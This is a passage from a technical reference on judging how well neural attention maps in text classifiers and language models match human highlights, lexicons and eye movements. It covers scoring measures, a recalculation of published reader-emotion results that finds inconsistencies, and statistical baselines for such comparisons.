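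Changing the selected heads gives better evidence for them. When Tang and colleagues made these heads attend more strongly to the content words they already favoured, Gemma's score for recognising emotions in conversations (F1 averaged over the emotions) rose from 52.3 to 59.9 percent. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers lowered the score to 45.6 percent on average. This shows that the selected heads matter for the task, though the boosted words included neutral ones.

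In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write 200 replies to emotional messages. They divided the average attention per emotion-related token by the average per other token in the message and got 1.89. For the soup review, the same calculation gives (.45 / 2) / (.55 / 8) = 3.27. This is higher than the ratio to the base rate, 2.25, because it compares marked words with unmarked words only, and it has no upper limit, while the ratio to the base rate does. So the 1.89 is not on the same scale as the ratios for the selected heads, and it doesn't indicate a stronger preference.

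Bollepally and colleagues also marked words differently, using the model's hidden states instead of a lexicon. They computed the average hidden state for texts about each emotion and subtracted the average over all texts, which gives a direction for that emotion. They counted a token as emotion-related if the cosine between its hidden state and the direction was at least .10. Both the attention and the marks therefore came from the model, so the ratio doesn't show whether people would find the same words emotional. Since hidden states contain context, a neutral word after an emotional one could also be counted.

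The ratio is computed within the message, so it also leaves out how little attention the message received overall. On average, only 5.8 percent went to the user's message, while 44.7 percent went to the instructions and chat formatting, 34.8 percent to the start token and 14.7 percent to the reply so far.

### What changes each score

The table uses the soup review with its two lexicon marks. Scores that require selecting words use the top two, and the column for uniform attention assumes random tie-breaking.

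| Measure | Soup review | Uniform attention | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, full weights | .733 | .447 | Attention on marked words and the evenness of all weights | Low-ranked marked words, if another has a large weight |
| Hit rate | .50 | .20 | Marked words among those selected | Extra unmarked words, if the rule selects more |
| Binary cosine | .50 | .20 | Hits and the number of selected words | Sizes of the weights |
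| Token F1 | .50 | .20 | Missed marked words and selected unmarked ones | Sizes of the weights and whether words form a phrase |
| Span overlap | .50 | Depends on span lengths | Whether selected phrases match marked ones | Partial matches at or below the threshold |
| Share / base rate | 2.25 | 1 | Total attention on marked words | How marked words divide it |
| Per-word ratio | 3.27 | 1 | Average attention on marked and unmarked words | How marked words divide it, and attention outside the text |

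## A published test recalculated

Two studies of readers' emotions, Anoop et al. (2022) and Kadan et al. (2023), report high agreement on AUC, cosine similarity and hit rate. Anoop Kadan led both and signed the first "Anoop K." Both studies score a hybrid map, which keeps the attention weights of marked words and sets all other weights to zero. As a result, the three measures all measure the same thing, and attention to irrelevant words doesn't lower the score.

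### Predicting how readers will feel

The classifier takes a short news item and predicts how readers' reactions divide among anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The sample record in the University of Calicut's *REN-20k*, the largest dataset in the 2023 study, has the headline "Countries ban China arrivals as virus death toll hits 213". Readers' votes were 75 percent fear, 20 percent sadness and 5 percent anger, and a perfect classifier would predict those shares.

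The 2022 study used three datasets. REN-10k has 10,272 Rappler items with at least 528,327 votes in total. Each item is a headline and an abstract, together about 30 words long. RENh-4k has 4,000 similar items, and SemEval-2007 has 1,246 short headlines. The 2023 study kept RENh-4k and SemEval-2007 but replaced REN-10k with REN-20k, which has 20,474 articles from the same years.

The network in the 2022 study is a two-directional LSTM that starts from ready-made word vectors. Its attention layer differs in one respect from Yang and colleagues' layer, which compares every hidden state with one fixed query. Here the last hidden state, hₙ, serves as the query, so the standard for what is relevant changes from text to text. The score of state hᵢ is

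uᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + U hₙ)

where v, W and U are parameters that the network learns. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted shares and the readers' votes.

On REN-10k, the emotion with the largest predicted share was also the readers' top emotion in 60.55 percent of texts, compared with 55.11 percent for the best rival method.

### The test with equal weights

Before examining the attention maps, Anoop and colleagues checked that attention made a difference. They reasoned that there is no point in interpreting the weights if the network predicts equally well without them. So they rebuilt it with equal weights for all words. Here is the share of texts with the right top emotion, along with the results of a two-directional LSTM that has no attention layer at all:

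| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | No attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REN-10k | 60.55% | 54.36% | 52.80% |
| RENh-4k | 50.50% | 46.87% | 45.00% |
| SemEval-2007 | 52.60% | 46.98% | 49.89% |

Anoop and colleagues also found that learned weights did better on all four of their other performance measures. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant on every dataset (p < .01). The gains of 3.6 to 6.2 points are much larger than the 1.2-point gain in Yang and colleagues' experiment on Yelp reviews.

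The SemEval result is the least secure. A fifth of that dataset is about 250 headlines, so a gain of 5.6 points is about 14 headlines. The network with equal weights also did worse there than the one without an attention layer, which learned attention beat by only 2.7 points.

### From two maps to a third

The hybrid map's entry for word i is αᵢrᵢ, where αᵢ is the word's attention weight and rᵢ is its entry in the reference map of lexicon words and names. The studies call the reference map the external map. In the soup review, the hybrid map has .35 for "cold", .10 for "rude" and eight zeros, including "not", which had an attention weight of .15, and "soup", which had .12. The studies also use a binary version, which replaces every entry above zero with a 1.

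Anoop and colleagues score the continuous version with AUC, which they call "behavioural similarity", and the binary version with the cosine and hit rate from the previous section. The average AUC covers all texts, while the average cosine and hit rate leave out texts with no marked words. Anoop and colleagues say work by Sen and colleagues motivated the AUC measure. But Sen and colleagues scored the network's whole attention map against the words people highlighted, so attention to a word nobody highlighted could lower the score.

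### The published scores

These are the scores from 2022:

| Dataset | Lexicon | AUC | Cosine | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REN-10k | DepecheMood++ | .8829 | .8296 | .9043 |
| REN-10k | EmoWordNet | .8497 | .8010 | .8901 |
| RENh-4k | DepecheMood++ | .7096 | .6851 | .7648 |
| RENh-4k | EmoWordNet | .6988 | .6606 | .7205 |
| SemEval-2007 | DepecheMood++ | .8092 | .8203 | .8981 |
| SemEval-2007 | EmoWordNet | .8040 | .7919 | .8624 |

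Anoop and colleagues point out that even the lowest AUC, .6988, is above .5, which they take to mean no similarity. They also note that the scores and the prediction accuracy are both highest on REN-10k and lowest on RENh-4k.

In their 2023 study, Kadan and colleagues tested whether better word vectors would improve the attention. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "happy" and "sad", which occur in similar contexts, get similar vectors. They adjusted a standard set of vectors to reflect emotional content and fed them to the same kind of network. Their complete system joins this recurrent network to XLNet, a transformer, and predicts the top emotion correctly in 76.68 percent of REN-20k texts. The attention test covers only the recurrent network, so its scores don't describe the attention inside the transformer.

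Kadan (2023), in *Textual Affect*, a doctoral thesis, gives the same definitions and scores. For the network with emotion-enriched vectors, they are:

| Dataset | Lexicon | AUC | Cosine | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REN-20k | DepecheMood++ | .9537 | .9603 | .9438 |
| REN-20k | EmoWordNet | .9098 | .8490 | .9413 |
| RENh-4k | DepecheMood++ | .8182 | .8636 | .8071 |
| RENh-4k | EmoWordNet | .8104 | .8128 | .7551 |
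| SemEval-2007 | DepecheMood++ | .9001 | .8821 | .8999 |
| SemEval-2007 | EmoWordNet | .8896 | .8090 | .8873 |

All 18 scores are higher than those of the network with ordinary vectors. Under the REN-20k heading, for example, the AUC with DepecheMood++ rises from .8829 to .9537.

One headline shows the result the team hoped for. Anger made up 55 percent of readers' reactions to "Greek police hunt embassy attackers". The network with ordinary vectors gave "attackers" no attention and predicted 19 percent anger. With the enriched vectors, it attended to that word and predicted 47 percent.

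### Three measures, one number

Neither study includes calculations of what its definitions imply. The calculations below are this reference's own. They use the printed formulas and tables, not the code that Kadan and colleagues link from their project page, so they can't establish what the program computed.

Take a text with P marked and N unmarked words, and let h be its hit rate, the share of marked words with an attention weight above zero. In the hybrid map, all N unmarked words have a zero. To find the AUC, pair a marked word with an unmarked one:

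- If the marked word has some attention, it beats the unmarked word's zero and scores 1. This happens in a share h of the pairs.
- If the marked word has no attention, the two zeros tie and score ½. This happens in the remaining 1 − h.

The total is

AUC = h · 1 + (1 − h) · ½ = (1 + h) / 2

The cosine is the square root of h, as the previous section showed. Once we know the hit rate of a text, the other two scores add nothing:

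| Hit rate | AUC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .75 | .875 | .866 |
| .50 | .75 | .707 |
| .25 | .625 | .50 |
| 0 | .50 | undefined |

The soup review scores 1 on all three measures because "cold" and "rude" both receive some attention. Its full attention map scored only .844 on AUC and .733 on cosine.

All three hybrid scores would stay at 1 even if the classifier put almost no attention on the marked words, "cold" and "rude". Suppose it put .92 of its attention on the opening "The" and .001 on each marked word, and divided the remaining .078 equally among the other seven words. The AUC of the full map would be 0, the worst possible, because both marked words would rank below all the others.

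Anoop and colleagues built a network with equal attention weights to show what happens without learned attention. That network would also get a perfect score on each of their measures, beating the network they were studying.

The formula also makes .5 the lowest possible AUC for a hybrid map, which a text receives when none of its marked words has any attention. In an ordinary comparison, .5 is the chance level, and scores can fall below it. Exceeding .5 is therefore no evidence of similarity for a hybrid map. Under the printed definitions, an average of .6988 would correspond to attention on about 40 percent of the marked words.

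Anoop and colleagues examined attention maps by eye and found that, in most of the wrong predictions they looked at, words such as "says", "year", "almost" and "since" had high weights. They suspected that this was a major reason for the errors. The measures miss this pattern because, before scoring, the hybrid map deletes the weight of any word that the reference map leaves unmarked.

### Checking the tables

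Softmax weights are never zero, so all three scores should be 1 for every text that has these scores, but none of the published averages is 1. The program must have treated some words as having no attention, as the thesis does with "attackers", but the studies don't explain how a weight could become zero.

Rounding small weights down to zero may have produced some of the zeros, but text length alone doesn't explain the differences in hit rate. Rounding would affect long texts more, because their weights are smaller. Yet the hit rate with DepecheMood++ is nearly the same for five-word headlines (.8981) as for REN-10k's 30-word texts (.9043), and only .7648 for RENh-4k, whose texts are also about 30 words long. Words without a ready-made vector, or a mismatch between the words the recogniser received and those that reached the network, could also produce zeros.

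A second check does not depend on what produced the zeros. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number, so each text's cosine must be at least as large as its hit rate. Both averages leave out the same texts, so the mean cosine can't be below the mean hit rate. But the mean cosine is lower in all six rows of the 2022 table. On REN-10k with DepecheMood++, a mean hit rate of .904 requires a mean cosine between .904 and .951, and the printed value is .830. For the enriched network, three of the six rows break the rule (REN-20k with EmoWordNet, and SemEval-2007 with both lexicons).

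The AUC values also look too low. A mean hit rate of .9043 implies a mean AUC of .952, but the printed value is .8829. The printed AUC is below the implied one in all twelve rows. This is weaker evidence, because a text in which every word is marked has a hit rate and a cosine but no AUC. If the program skipped such texts, the two averages cover different sets of texts, and the printed AUC doesn't have to match the implied one.

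There may be many texts like this. DepecheMood++ contains 94.69 percent of the distinct words in the SemEval headlines. If every running word had the same chance of being marked, independently of the others, a five-word headline would have no unmarked word with a probability of

.9469⁵ = .76

About 76 percent of the headlines would then have no AUC. The true figure depends on how often the missing words occur and on how many of them the recogniser marks as names. With EmoWordNet, the same calculation gives 48 percent.

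The printed formula for AUC divides by the total number of texts, and neither study states how it handles headlines that have no AUC. Suppose these make up 76 percent of the headlines. Counting each as 0 would limit the average to .24, and counting each as .5 would limit it to .62. Counting each as 1 would put it at .88 or higher, since the remaining headlines score at least .5 with a hybrid map. None of these simple rules gives the published .8092. Leaving the headlines out could, but then the score would describe about a quarter of the dataset, or roughly 60 headlines if the team scored only the test set.

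### The same scores for two datasets

The 2023 study compares the enriched network with a baseline that uses ordinary word vectors. The baseline's scores for RENh-4k and SemEval-2007 are the same as in 2022, which is unsurprising because the datasets and the network's accuracy are also the same.

However, all six scores under the REN-20k heading (two AUCs, two cosines and two hit rates) match the 2022 scores for REN-10k to four decimals. Yet REN-20k has twice as many articles, and the same baseline predicts the top emotion correctly in 63.62 percent of its texts, compared with 60.55 percent for REN-10k. The lexicon coverage also differs, at 77.02 percent in Kadan's thesis and 80.26 percent in the 2022 paper. Separate runs on different texts would be unlikely to produce the same six scores.

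Most likely, someone copied the 2022 scores into the new table. If the enriched network's scores do come from REN-20k, the two networks were trained on different amounts of data, and the extra articles may account for part of the rise from .8829 to .9537. If the team ran both networks on REN-10k and printed the wrong heading, the comparison is fair and only the heading needs correcting. The thesis repeats the numbers under the REN-20k heading, and the project page has no correction.

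The other two datasets don't have this problem. With DepecheMood++, the AUC rose from .7096 to .8182 on RENh-4k and from .8092 to .9001 on SemEval-2007.

### How the numbers could have arisen

A program can easily differ from the formulas that later describe it, and one small difference would account for every cosine in both tables. So the contradictions don't mean that anybody invented results.

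The formula calls for the binary hybrid map. If the program used the continuous one, unequal weights would lower the cosine. For the soup review, the weights of .35 and .10 would give

.45 / (√2 · √(.35² + .10²)) = .874

even though the hit rate is 1. A continuous cosine can be anything up to the square root of the hit rate, and all twelve published averages respect that limit. It would still ignore attention to unmarked words, but it would measure how evenly the marked words share their attention.

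The program may instead have scored the full attention map, as Sen and colleagues did, and the hybrid map may appear only in the written account. The AUC values would then be much more informative than the definitions suggest. An AUC of .8829 would mean that a marked word outranked an unmarked one in about 88 percent of pairs in an average text.

The SemEval scores are some evidence that the measures were less redundant than their formulas imply. With DepecheMood++, the enriched vectors raised the AUC by .091 but the hit rate by only .002. If both depended on the hit rate alone, we would expect them to move together, unless the few headlines that have an AUC behaved very differently from the rest. We can't tell from the published tables which map the program used.

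### Which conclusions stand

The hybrid map makes more sense in light of what the 2023 study aimed to measure, which was how many of a text's emotion words and names the attention had picked up. A hit rate is a reasonable measure of that, provided there is a sensible rule for what counts as picked up, and attention to other words is irrelevant to it. The study also only needed to compare two kinds of word vectors on the same texts with the same marks, so a lexicon that marks too many words would affect the results for both.

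The paper's finding that learned attention helps the network predict readers' emotions still stands, because it is based on accuracy and uses neither the lexicons nor the hybrid map. It shows that unequal weights helped, but not which words made them useful.

The enriched vectors also improved accuracy, from 63.62 to 65.09 percent on REN-20k, from 50.50 to 51.98 on RENh-4k and from 52.60 to 56.20 on SemEval-2007. These gains are small, amounting to about 12 news items on RENh-4k and 9 headlines on SemEval-2007. Kadan and colleagues tested the significance of their complete system's lead over its best rival, but did not test these gains.

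The enriched network probably gave some attention to more of the marked words, at least on RENh-4k and SemEval-2007, where every score moved in that direction. It is less certain that it preferred them to other words, because a network that spreads its attention more evenly leaves fewer words at zero, which raises its hit rate for words of every kind. The examples in the thesis suggest that the enriched network's attention was instead less even. The network with ordinary vectors gave similar weights to "car" and "danger", while the enriched one put more on "danger". However, the thesis includes only five such pairs of maps.

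Accuracy was higher on the datasets with higher overlap, but this is weak evidence that attending to marked words improves predictions. There are only three datasets, and two unrelated rankings of three things agree by chance one time in six. The datasets also differ in size, text length and number of voters.

The conclusion that the attention "highly relies on emotion words and named entities" doesn't follow from the scores as defined. Equal weights would get a perfect score on the same test, and so would a network that put nearly all its attention on "the". If the program in fact scored the full map, the AUC values could support the claim that marked words tended to get more attention than unmarked ones, but not that the predictions depended on the marked words.

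Scoring the full attention maps would take little work. The code is public, and the University of Calicut provides REN-20k on request for non-commercial research. The scoring requires no new annotation, and no new training if the trained networks are available.

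## Judging a score against chance, simple rules and human agreement

The soup review's AUC of .844 means little on its own. A map that favoured adjectives or rare words might score as high, and two people highlighting the same review might score lower against each other. The papers that reported the readers' emotion scores in the previous section didn't include even a random baseline, so we can't tell how much of each score is due to chance.

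### What each comparison rules out

Each baseline keeps some features of the real attention map and discards others. If the real map scores higher, the features the baseline kept can't fully explain the map's agreement with human annotators.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The text's own weights in random order | Text length and the unevenness of the weights | Luck |
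| Equal weights | Text length and base rate | A score that comes from the base rate |
| The attention map of another text of the same length | Preferences for certain positions | A habit of attending to the start or end |
| An untrained network with the same word vectors | Architecture and ready-made vectors | Agreement that existed before training |
| Weights shuffled among words of the same part of speech | Preferences for adjectives, nouns and so on | A preference for word classes |
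| Words ranked by rarity in general English | Word frequency | A preference for rare words |

Shuffled weights and equal weights can give different chance levels. The soup review has a cosine of .733, and equal weights score .447. Shuffling its weights gives an average of only .326, because the large weight of .35 usually falls on an unmarked word. A score above .326 shows that the large weights are better placed than in a random shuffle, and a score above .447 shows that the map is closer to the marks than equal weights are.

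A stricter baseline swaps weights only between words of the same part of speech. "Cold" and "rude" are the only adjectives in the soup review, so swapping their weights leaves the AUC at .844, as does swapping the weights of "soup" and "waiter". This review provides no evidence that the classifier attends to anything more specific than adjectives. A review with both marked and unmarked adjectives, such as "rude" and "wooden", could provide such evidence.

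### A permutation test within documents

A permutation test shows how often shuffled attention would score as high as the real attention:

1. Compute the AUC of each text and average over texts.
2. Within each text, assign its attention weights to its words at random, then compute the average again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say B = 9,999.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled averages at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

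Weights stay within their own text because they depend on its length.

For a single short text, we can count all the possibilities. The two marked words of the soup review can receive 45 different pairs of weights, and five of these pairs score .844 or more, so p is 5/45 = .11. Even a perfect ranking would only give p = 1/45 = .022, so evidence has to come from many texts.

With many texts, however, the test detects differences that are too small to matter. For a text with n words, P of them marked and N unmarked, the AUC of a random ranking without ties has a standard deviation of

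√((n + 1) / (12 · P · N))

If attention ranks words at random, the AUC for a 50-word review with 11 marked words has a standard deviation of about .10. The mean over 500 such reviews has a standard error of .0045, so a mean AUC of .51 would be statistically significant even though it is only .01 above chance. A paper should report the size of the gain over the baseline along with the p-value.

Free shuffling also breaks up phrases. People often highlight several words in a row, and neighbouring attention weights can be similar too. The shuffled scores then vary too little, which makes p too small. A remedy that keeps neighbours together is to rotate the whole map by a random number of positions, moving values that fall off the end back to the start.

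### A paired bootstrap for two models

To compare two models, the researcher scores both on the same texts and computes the difference in score for each text. The researcher then uses the bootstrap, drawing texts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, and averages their differences. After 10,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95 percent of these averages is a 95 percent confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference between the models is unlikely to come from the choice of texts.

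Pairing the two models' scores by review matters because some texts are hard for both models. Suppose each model's AUC has a standard deviation of .15 across 400 reviews, and the two models' scores correlate at .8. With pairing, the 95% interval extends about .009 on either side of the mean difference. Without pairing, it would extend about .021, and we could not distinguish a real advantage of .015 from zero.

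Bootstrap intervals can also show that a study is too small. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) measured how often language models agreed with a lawyer about whether selected passages justified a court outcome. The scores came from 30 documents, and the intervals showed that they were unreliable.

The bootstrap treats both models as fixed, but retraining a network from a different random start changes its attention, so the researcher should train each model several times and report that variation too. If texts come in groups, such as several articles about one event, the bootstrap should draw whole groups.

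### Fifteen thousand human maps

Sen and colleagues collected their human highlight maps, the Yelp-HAT dataset, through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers there earn more by working faster, so the team first checked whether they were working carefully. Workers spent 44 seconds and highlighted 9 words on 50-word reviews, compared with 70 seconds and 13 words on 100-word reviews, which suggests that they weren't clicking at random.

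Eight people then tried two ways of highlighting. In one, they read the review, decided on its sentiment, and reread it to highlight the words behind their decision. In the other, they highlighted as they read. Agreement was 73 percent for the read-first method and 69 percent for the other, and the read-first maps contained fewer words that contradicted the chosen sentiment. The team chose read-first for the main study, in which three workers annotated each of 5,000 reviews, but a pilot with eight people is weak evidence for that choice. Read-first maps also show how people justify a decision rather than how they reach it.

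Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a review was positive or negative. One restaurant review ended by recommending the place for a quick meal and advising everyone else to "look elsewhere". An annotator who judged it positive highlighted the recommendation, and one who judged it negative highlighted the warning.

Sen and colleagues combined the three annotators' maps of each review into a consensus map, which marks the words all three highlighted, and a union map, which marks the words at least one highlighted. In 50-word reviews, individual annotators highlighted 10 to 12 words on average, while the consensus map had 5 words and the union map had 22. These averages imply that two annotators shared between five and six words on average, compared with about 2.6 if they had highlighted at random.

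Eilertsen and colleagues compromise by marking a word if at least half of the annotators chose it. This requires two of three annotators but only one of two, so with two annotators the rule produces the union map.

### How three networks compared with people

Sen and colleagues trained a one-directional LSTM with attention, a two-directional one, and their word-selecting "rationale" model. They did this separately for reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words. These are the AUCs:

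| Comparison | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | .73–.75 | .71–.74 | .69–.71 |
| Two-directional network, single annotators | .69–.70 | .65–.66 | .61 |
| Two-directional network, consensus map | .79 | .73 | .63 |
| Two-directional network, union map | .64 | .62 | .60 |
| One-directional network, single annotators | .57–.59 | .57–.59 | .60 |
| Rationale model, single annotators | .62–.63 | .55 | .51–.52 |

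On 50-word reviews, the two-directional network classified 93 percent correctly and the one-directional network 91 percent, but their agreement with people differed by about .11. A likely reason is that the one-directional network's most useful hidden state may come after the word that people highlight. Two networks can be almost equally accurate and still have attention maps that look very different to a reader.

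Sen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and similarity to people both decline as reviews get longer, and they attribute this to mixed opinions and less obvious verdicts. This is true of the two-directional network and the rationale model, whose accuracy fell from 90 to 77 percent. But the one-directional network's similarity to people didn't fall. At 200 words, both attention networks were 88 percent accurate, and their AUCs differed by .01, which is within the variation the paper reports.

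The two-directional network matched the consensus map best, so it tended to rank words that everybody highlighted above more subjective choices. Agreement was lower at every length with the union map, which adds words that only one person chose.

### Parts of speech explain much of the agreement

Sen and colleagues also compared the parts of speech of selected words. They took as many of the network's most attended words as people had highlighted and correlated the two distributions over parts of speech. The two-directional network scored .99 and the one-directional network .93 on 50-word reviews. But random words scored .85, since nouns are common in any selection. The team therefore rescaled the scores so that random selection gets 0 and perfect similarity 1:

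adjusted score = (score − random score) / (1 − random score)

The adjusted score was .91 for the two-directional network, .66 for the rationale model and .54 for the one-directional network. At 200 words, the two-directional network's adjusted score was only .36.

Their detailed figures show how well a method could score by favoring certain word classes. The published shares for the whole dataset add up to only 32 percent, so the last column rescales them to 100 percent.

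| Word class | Consensus map | Two-directional network | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 26% | 26% | 7% |
| Adverbs and participles | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| Nouns | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Everything else | 9% | 12% | 46% |

Suppose a rule ranks adjectives first, then adverbs and participles, then nouns, then everything else. The consensus map marks about 10 percent of the words, so the unmarked words divide into roughly 5, 12, 33 and 50 percent across the four classes. Counting ties within a class as one half, the rule's AUC is

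.26 × .975 + .22 × .89 + .43 × .665 + .09 × .25 = .76

The network scored .79. The rule's figure is approximate, since it pools all reviews and uses an order chosen after seeing what people highlighted. Still, a rule that treats "delicious" and "wooden" alike would score close to the network. Most of the network's agreement with people could come from giving more weight to the right word classes, and shuffling its attention weights within each class would show how much of the agreement remains.

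### Positive words in negative reviews

For their last comparison, Sen and colleagues used published lists of positive and negative words. In each class of reviews, they divided the number of selected words with the opposite sentiment by the number with the matching sentiment.

| Selection | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | .06 | .20 |
| Two-directional network | .04 | .19 |
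| One-directional network | .06 | 2.28 |
| Rationale model | .08 | .44 |

In negative reviews, people selected one positive word for every five negative ones. The two-directional network selected them in almost the same ratio, while the one-directional network selected more than twice as many positive words as negative ones.

These rates have no random baseline. If negative reviews contained three positive words for every negative one, choosing words at random would give a rate of 3, and even the one-directional network would be selecting negative words more often than chance. The word lists also don't account for negation, as in "not good".

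### Why agreement between people is not a ceiling

A network could score higher than the .73 to .75 between annotators, because those scores compare binary maps, which lose points through ties, whereas the network's map ranks every word.

Suppose one reader of the soup review highlights only "cold", and another highlights "cold", "not" and "rude". Scored against the second reader's map, the first reader gets an AUC of .667 and the classifier's attention gets .929. But if asked to rank all ten words, the first reader might well have chosen "not" and "rude" next, and would then have scored 1. If we cut the classifier's map down to one word, it keeps only "cold" and also scores .667.

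The network's .79 against the consensus map isn't evidence that it outperforms people either, because the target is different. An annotator who highlighted 12 words of a 50-word review, including all five consensus words, would score .92 against the consensus map. That score is too high, since the annotator helped make the map. A fairer test would build the map from two annotators' highlights and score the third annotator and the network against it, with each selecting the same number of words.

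Another solution is to divide the people into two groups and measure how well one group's combined map predicts the other's. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, measuring in bits per fixation how well a map predicts where people look. One group's map scored 1.97 bits at predicting where the other group looked, and a model trained on their gaze scored 1.04. When the researchers shuffled the gaze records across training examples, so that the model learned from gaze at other images, its score fell to 0.01. The model's accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 55.8 percent.

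How annotators work also affects their agreement. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) for words that explain whether a sentence is grammatical. Its two annotators checked selections that a language model had already made, and starting from the same suggestions probably made them agree more than they would have with unmarked text.

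### A word-matching rule for pairs of sentences

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared attention with human highlights and with a simple rule. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" implies "People are riding bikes".

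The examples come from eSNLI, a dataset with about 180,000 training sentence pairs per class in which annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. They highlighted about 18 percent of words. The evaluation covers the roughly 3,000 test pairs in which the first sentence implies the second.

The model reads both sentences with the same bidirectional LSTM. For each sentence, it compares every word's hidden state with the final state of the other sentence, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. The rule needs no training on the task. It scores a word by summing the cosine similarities between the word's ready-made vector and the vectors of the words in the other sentence, leaving out stop words, then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. In the example, "bicycles" scores high because the other sentence contains "bikes".

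The rule matched the human highlights better than the attention did. Across the dataset, its scores correlated with the highlights at .52. Nguyen and colleagues then treated the rule as the reference map, marking every word above a threshold, and scored both the highlights and the attention against it:

| Threshold for the rule | AUC of human highlights | AUC of model attention |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .634 | .522 |
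| .6 | .636 | .527 |
| .7 | .648 | .557 |
| .8 | .645 | .571 |
| .9 | .627 | .555 |

The highlights agreed with the rule better than the attention did at 85 percent of the thresholds tried. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the highlights are binary and the attention is continuous, which normally favours attention.

The rule's success is somewhat surprising because it gives high scores to words repeated in both sentences, and the annotators were told to avoid those words and focus on less obvious connections. The correlations for individual pairs varied widely, and most weren't statistically significant. With sentences of perhaps ten words, even a fairly strong correlation may not be significant.

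The model's attention fell mostly on punctuation, determiners and other function words. The rule ignores stop words, which may explain part of its advantage. Applying the same filter to the attention would show whether the model ranked the remaining words sensibly.

The match may also be poor because the classifier uses shortcuts in the data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some topics, such as animals and the outdoors, are much more common in one class, and that a simple model can predict the label well from the second sentence alone. Attention that reflected such a shortcut would be faithful but not plausible.

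### Comparisons with eye movements

Eye-tracking records how long and how often a reader looks at each word, so people don't have to choose words. The resulting map has graded values, like an attention map. But a word's importance to the label is only one of many reasons people look at it longer.

*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) used two collections of sentences with sentiment labels. For ZuCo, 12 people read 400 sentences from movie reviews. For ETSA-II, seven people read and labelled 392 sentences from movie reviews, tweets and a quotation website.

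One study compared the words that received the most model attention with the words people looked at most. About 50 percent of the top four words on each list matched on ZuCo and about 40 percent on ETSA-II, more than with random attention. Two random selections of four words overlap by 22 percent on average in an 18-word sentence, but by 57 percent in the paper's seven-word main example, "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry". An overlap of 50 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the sentence lengths or the random score.

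The paper's rank correlations should also be interpreted carefully. Zhao and colleagues took the absolute value for each sentence before averaging, so the correlations between unrelated rankings no longer average zero. For 15-word sentences, they average about .21. The paper's baseline shows this effect, with correlations of .22 and .20 between learned and random attention.

Adjectives were overrepresented among the top four words, whether ranked by attention or by number of looks. On ZuCo, their share of the top four was 1.66 times their share of the sentence for attention, 1.92 times for number of looks and 1.03 times for random attention. On ETSA-II, the figures were 2.51, 1.57 and 1.10. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention, like human reading, focuses on important words.

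Their network is simpler than this conclusion suggests, because they left out the recurrent layer to study attention in isolation. A word's score therefore depends only on its own vector, so "mesmerizing" gets the same score in every sentence before the softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. The network has in effect learned a weighted word list, which in this experiment partly matched where people look.

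In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) added the simple baselines that this comparison lacks. They also used the ZuCo movie reviews, and compared the total time readers spent looking at each word with attention in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5. One baseline ranks words by rarity in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Another, the E-Z Reader, is a program from psychology that simulates reading without using any information about the task.

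Both baselines matched the readers better than any transformer did (p < .05). Averaged last-layer attention correlated weakly or not at all with looking time. Attention flow, which traces attention through all the layers, came close to the baselines. But when people searched Wikipedia sentences for relations between entities, BERT's attention flow did best, slightly ahead of the E-Z Reader.

Training BERT on the sentiment task didn't significantly change its correlation with the readers. Most of the agreement therefore existed before BERT learned the task, so it isn't evidence that BERT had learned which words decide the sentiment. Brandl and colleagues didn't test attention in recurrent classifiers, but a study of those could add word rarity as a baseline with almost no extra work.

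### What has changed with current language models

Newer studies have many more layers and heads to choose from. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes studies that examine early layers, final layers or several at once, with different measures and different results. With so many options, the best layer or head can beat an ordinary random baseline by luck. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles this with cross-validation, choosing the best head on some images and scoring it on others. It also compares the models with three standard programs that predict which parts of an image stand out.

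Newer models don't necessarily have more human-like attention. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) used an eye tracker to record the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Attention in BERT-type models matched people's gaze better than attention in Llama, Mistral and other models that process text from left to right. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched it less well than Llama 2, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 generally did worse than the base version.

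Some of the difference between BERT and Llama may come from adding up the attention each word receives from all the others, because Llama's causal mask gives early words more chances to receive attention. The study also picked each model's best layer using the same data on which it reported results. Word length alone correlated with reading time at .43, but the study doesn't use it as a baseline.

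In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls to compare human gaze with attention in 17 Llama, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. People and models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. The team first removed general preferences for certain positions from both gaze and attention. Attention from heads that favoured the odd symbol out correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, with an average correlation of .373.

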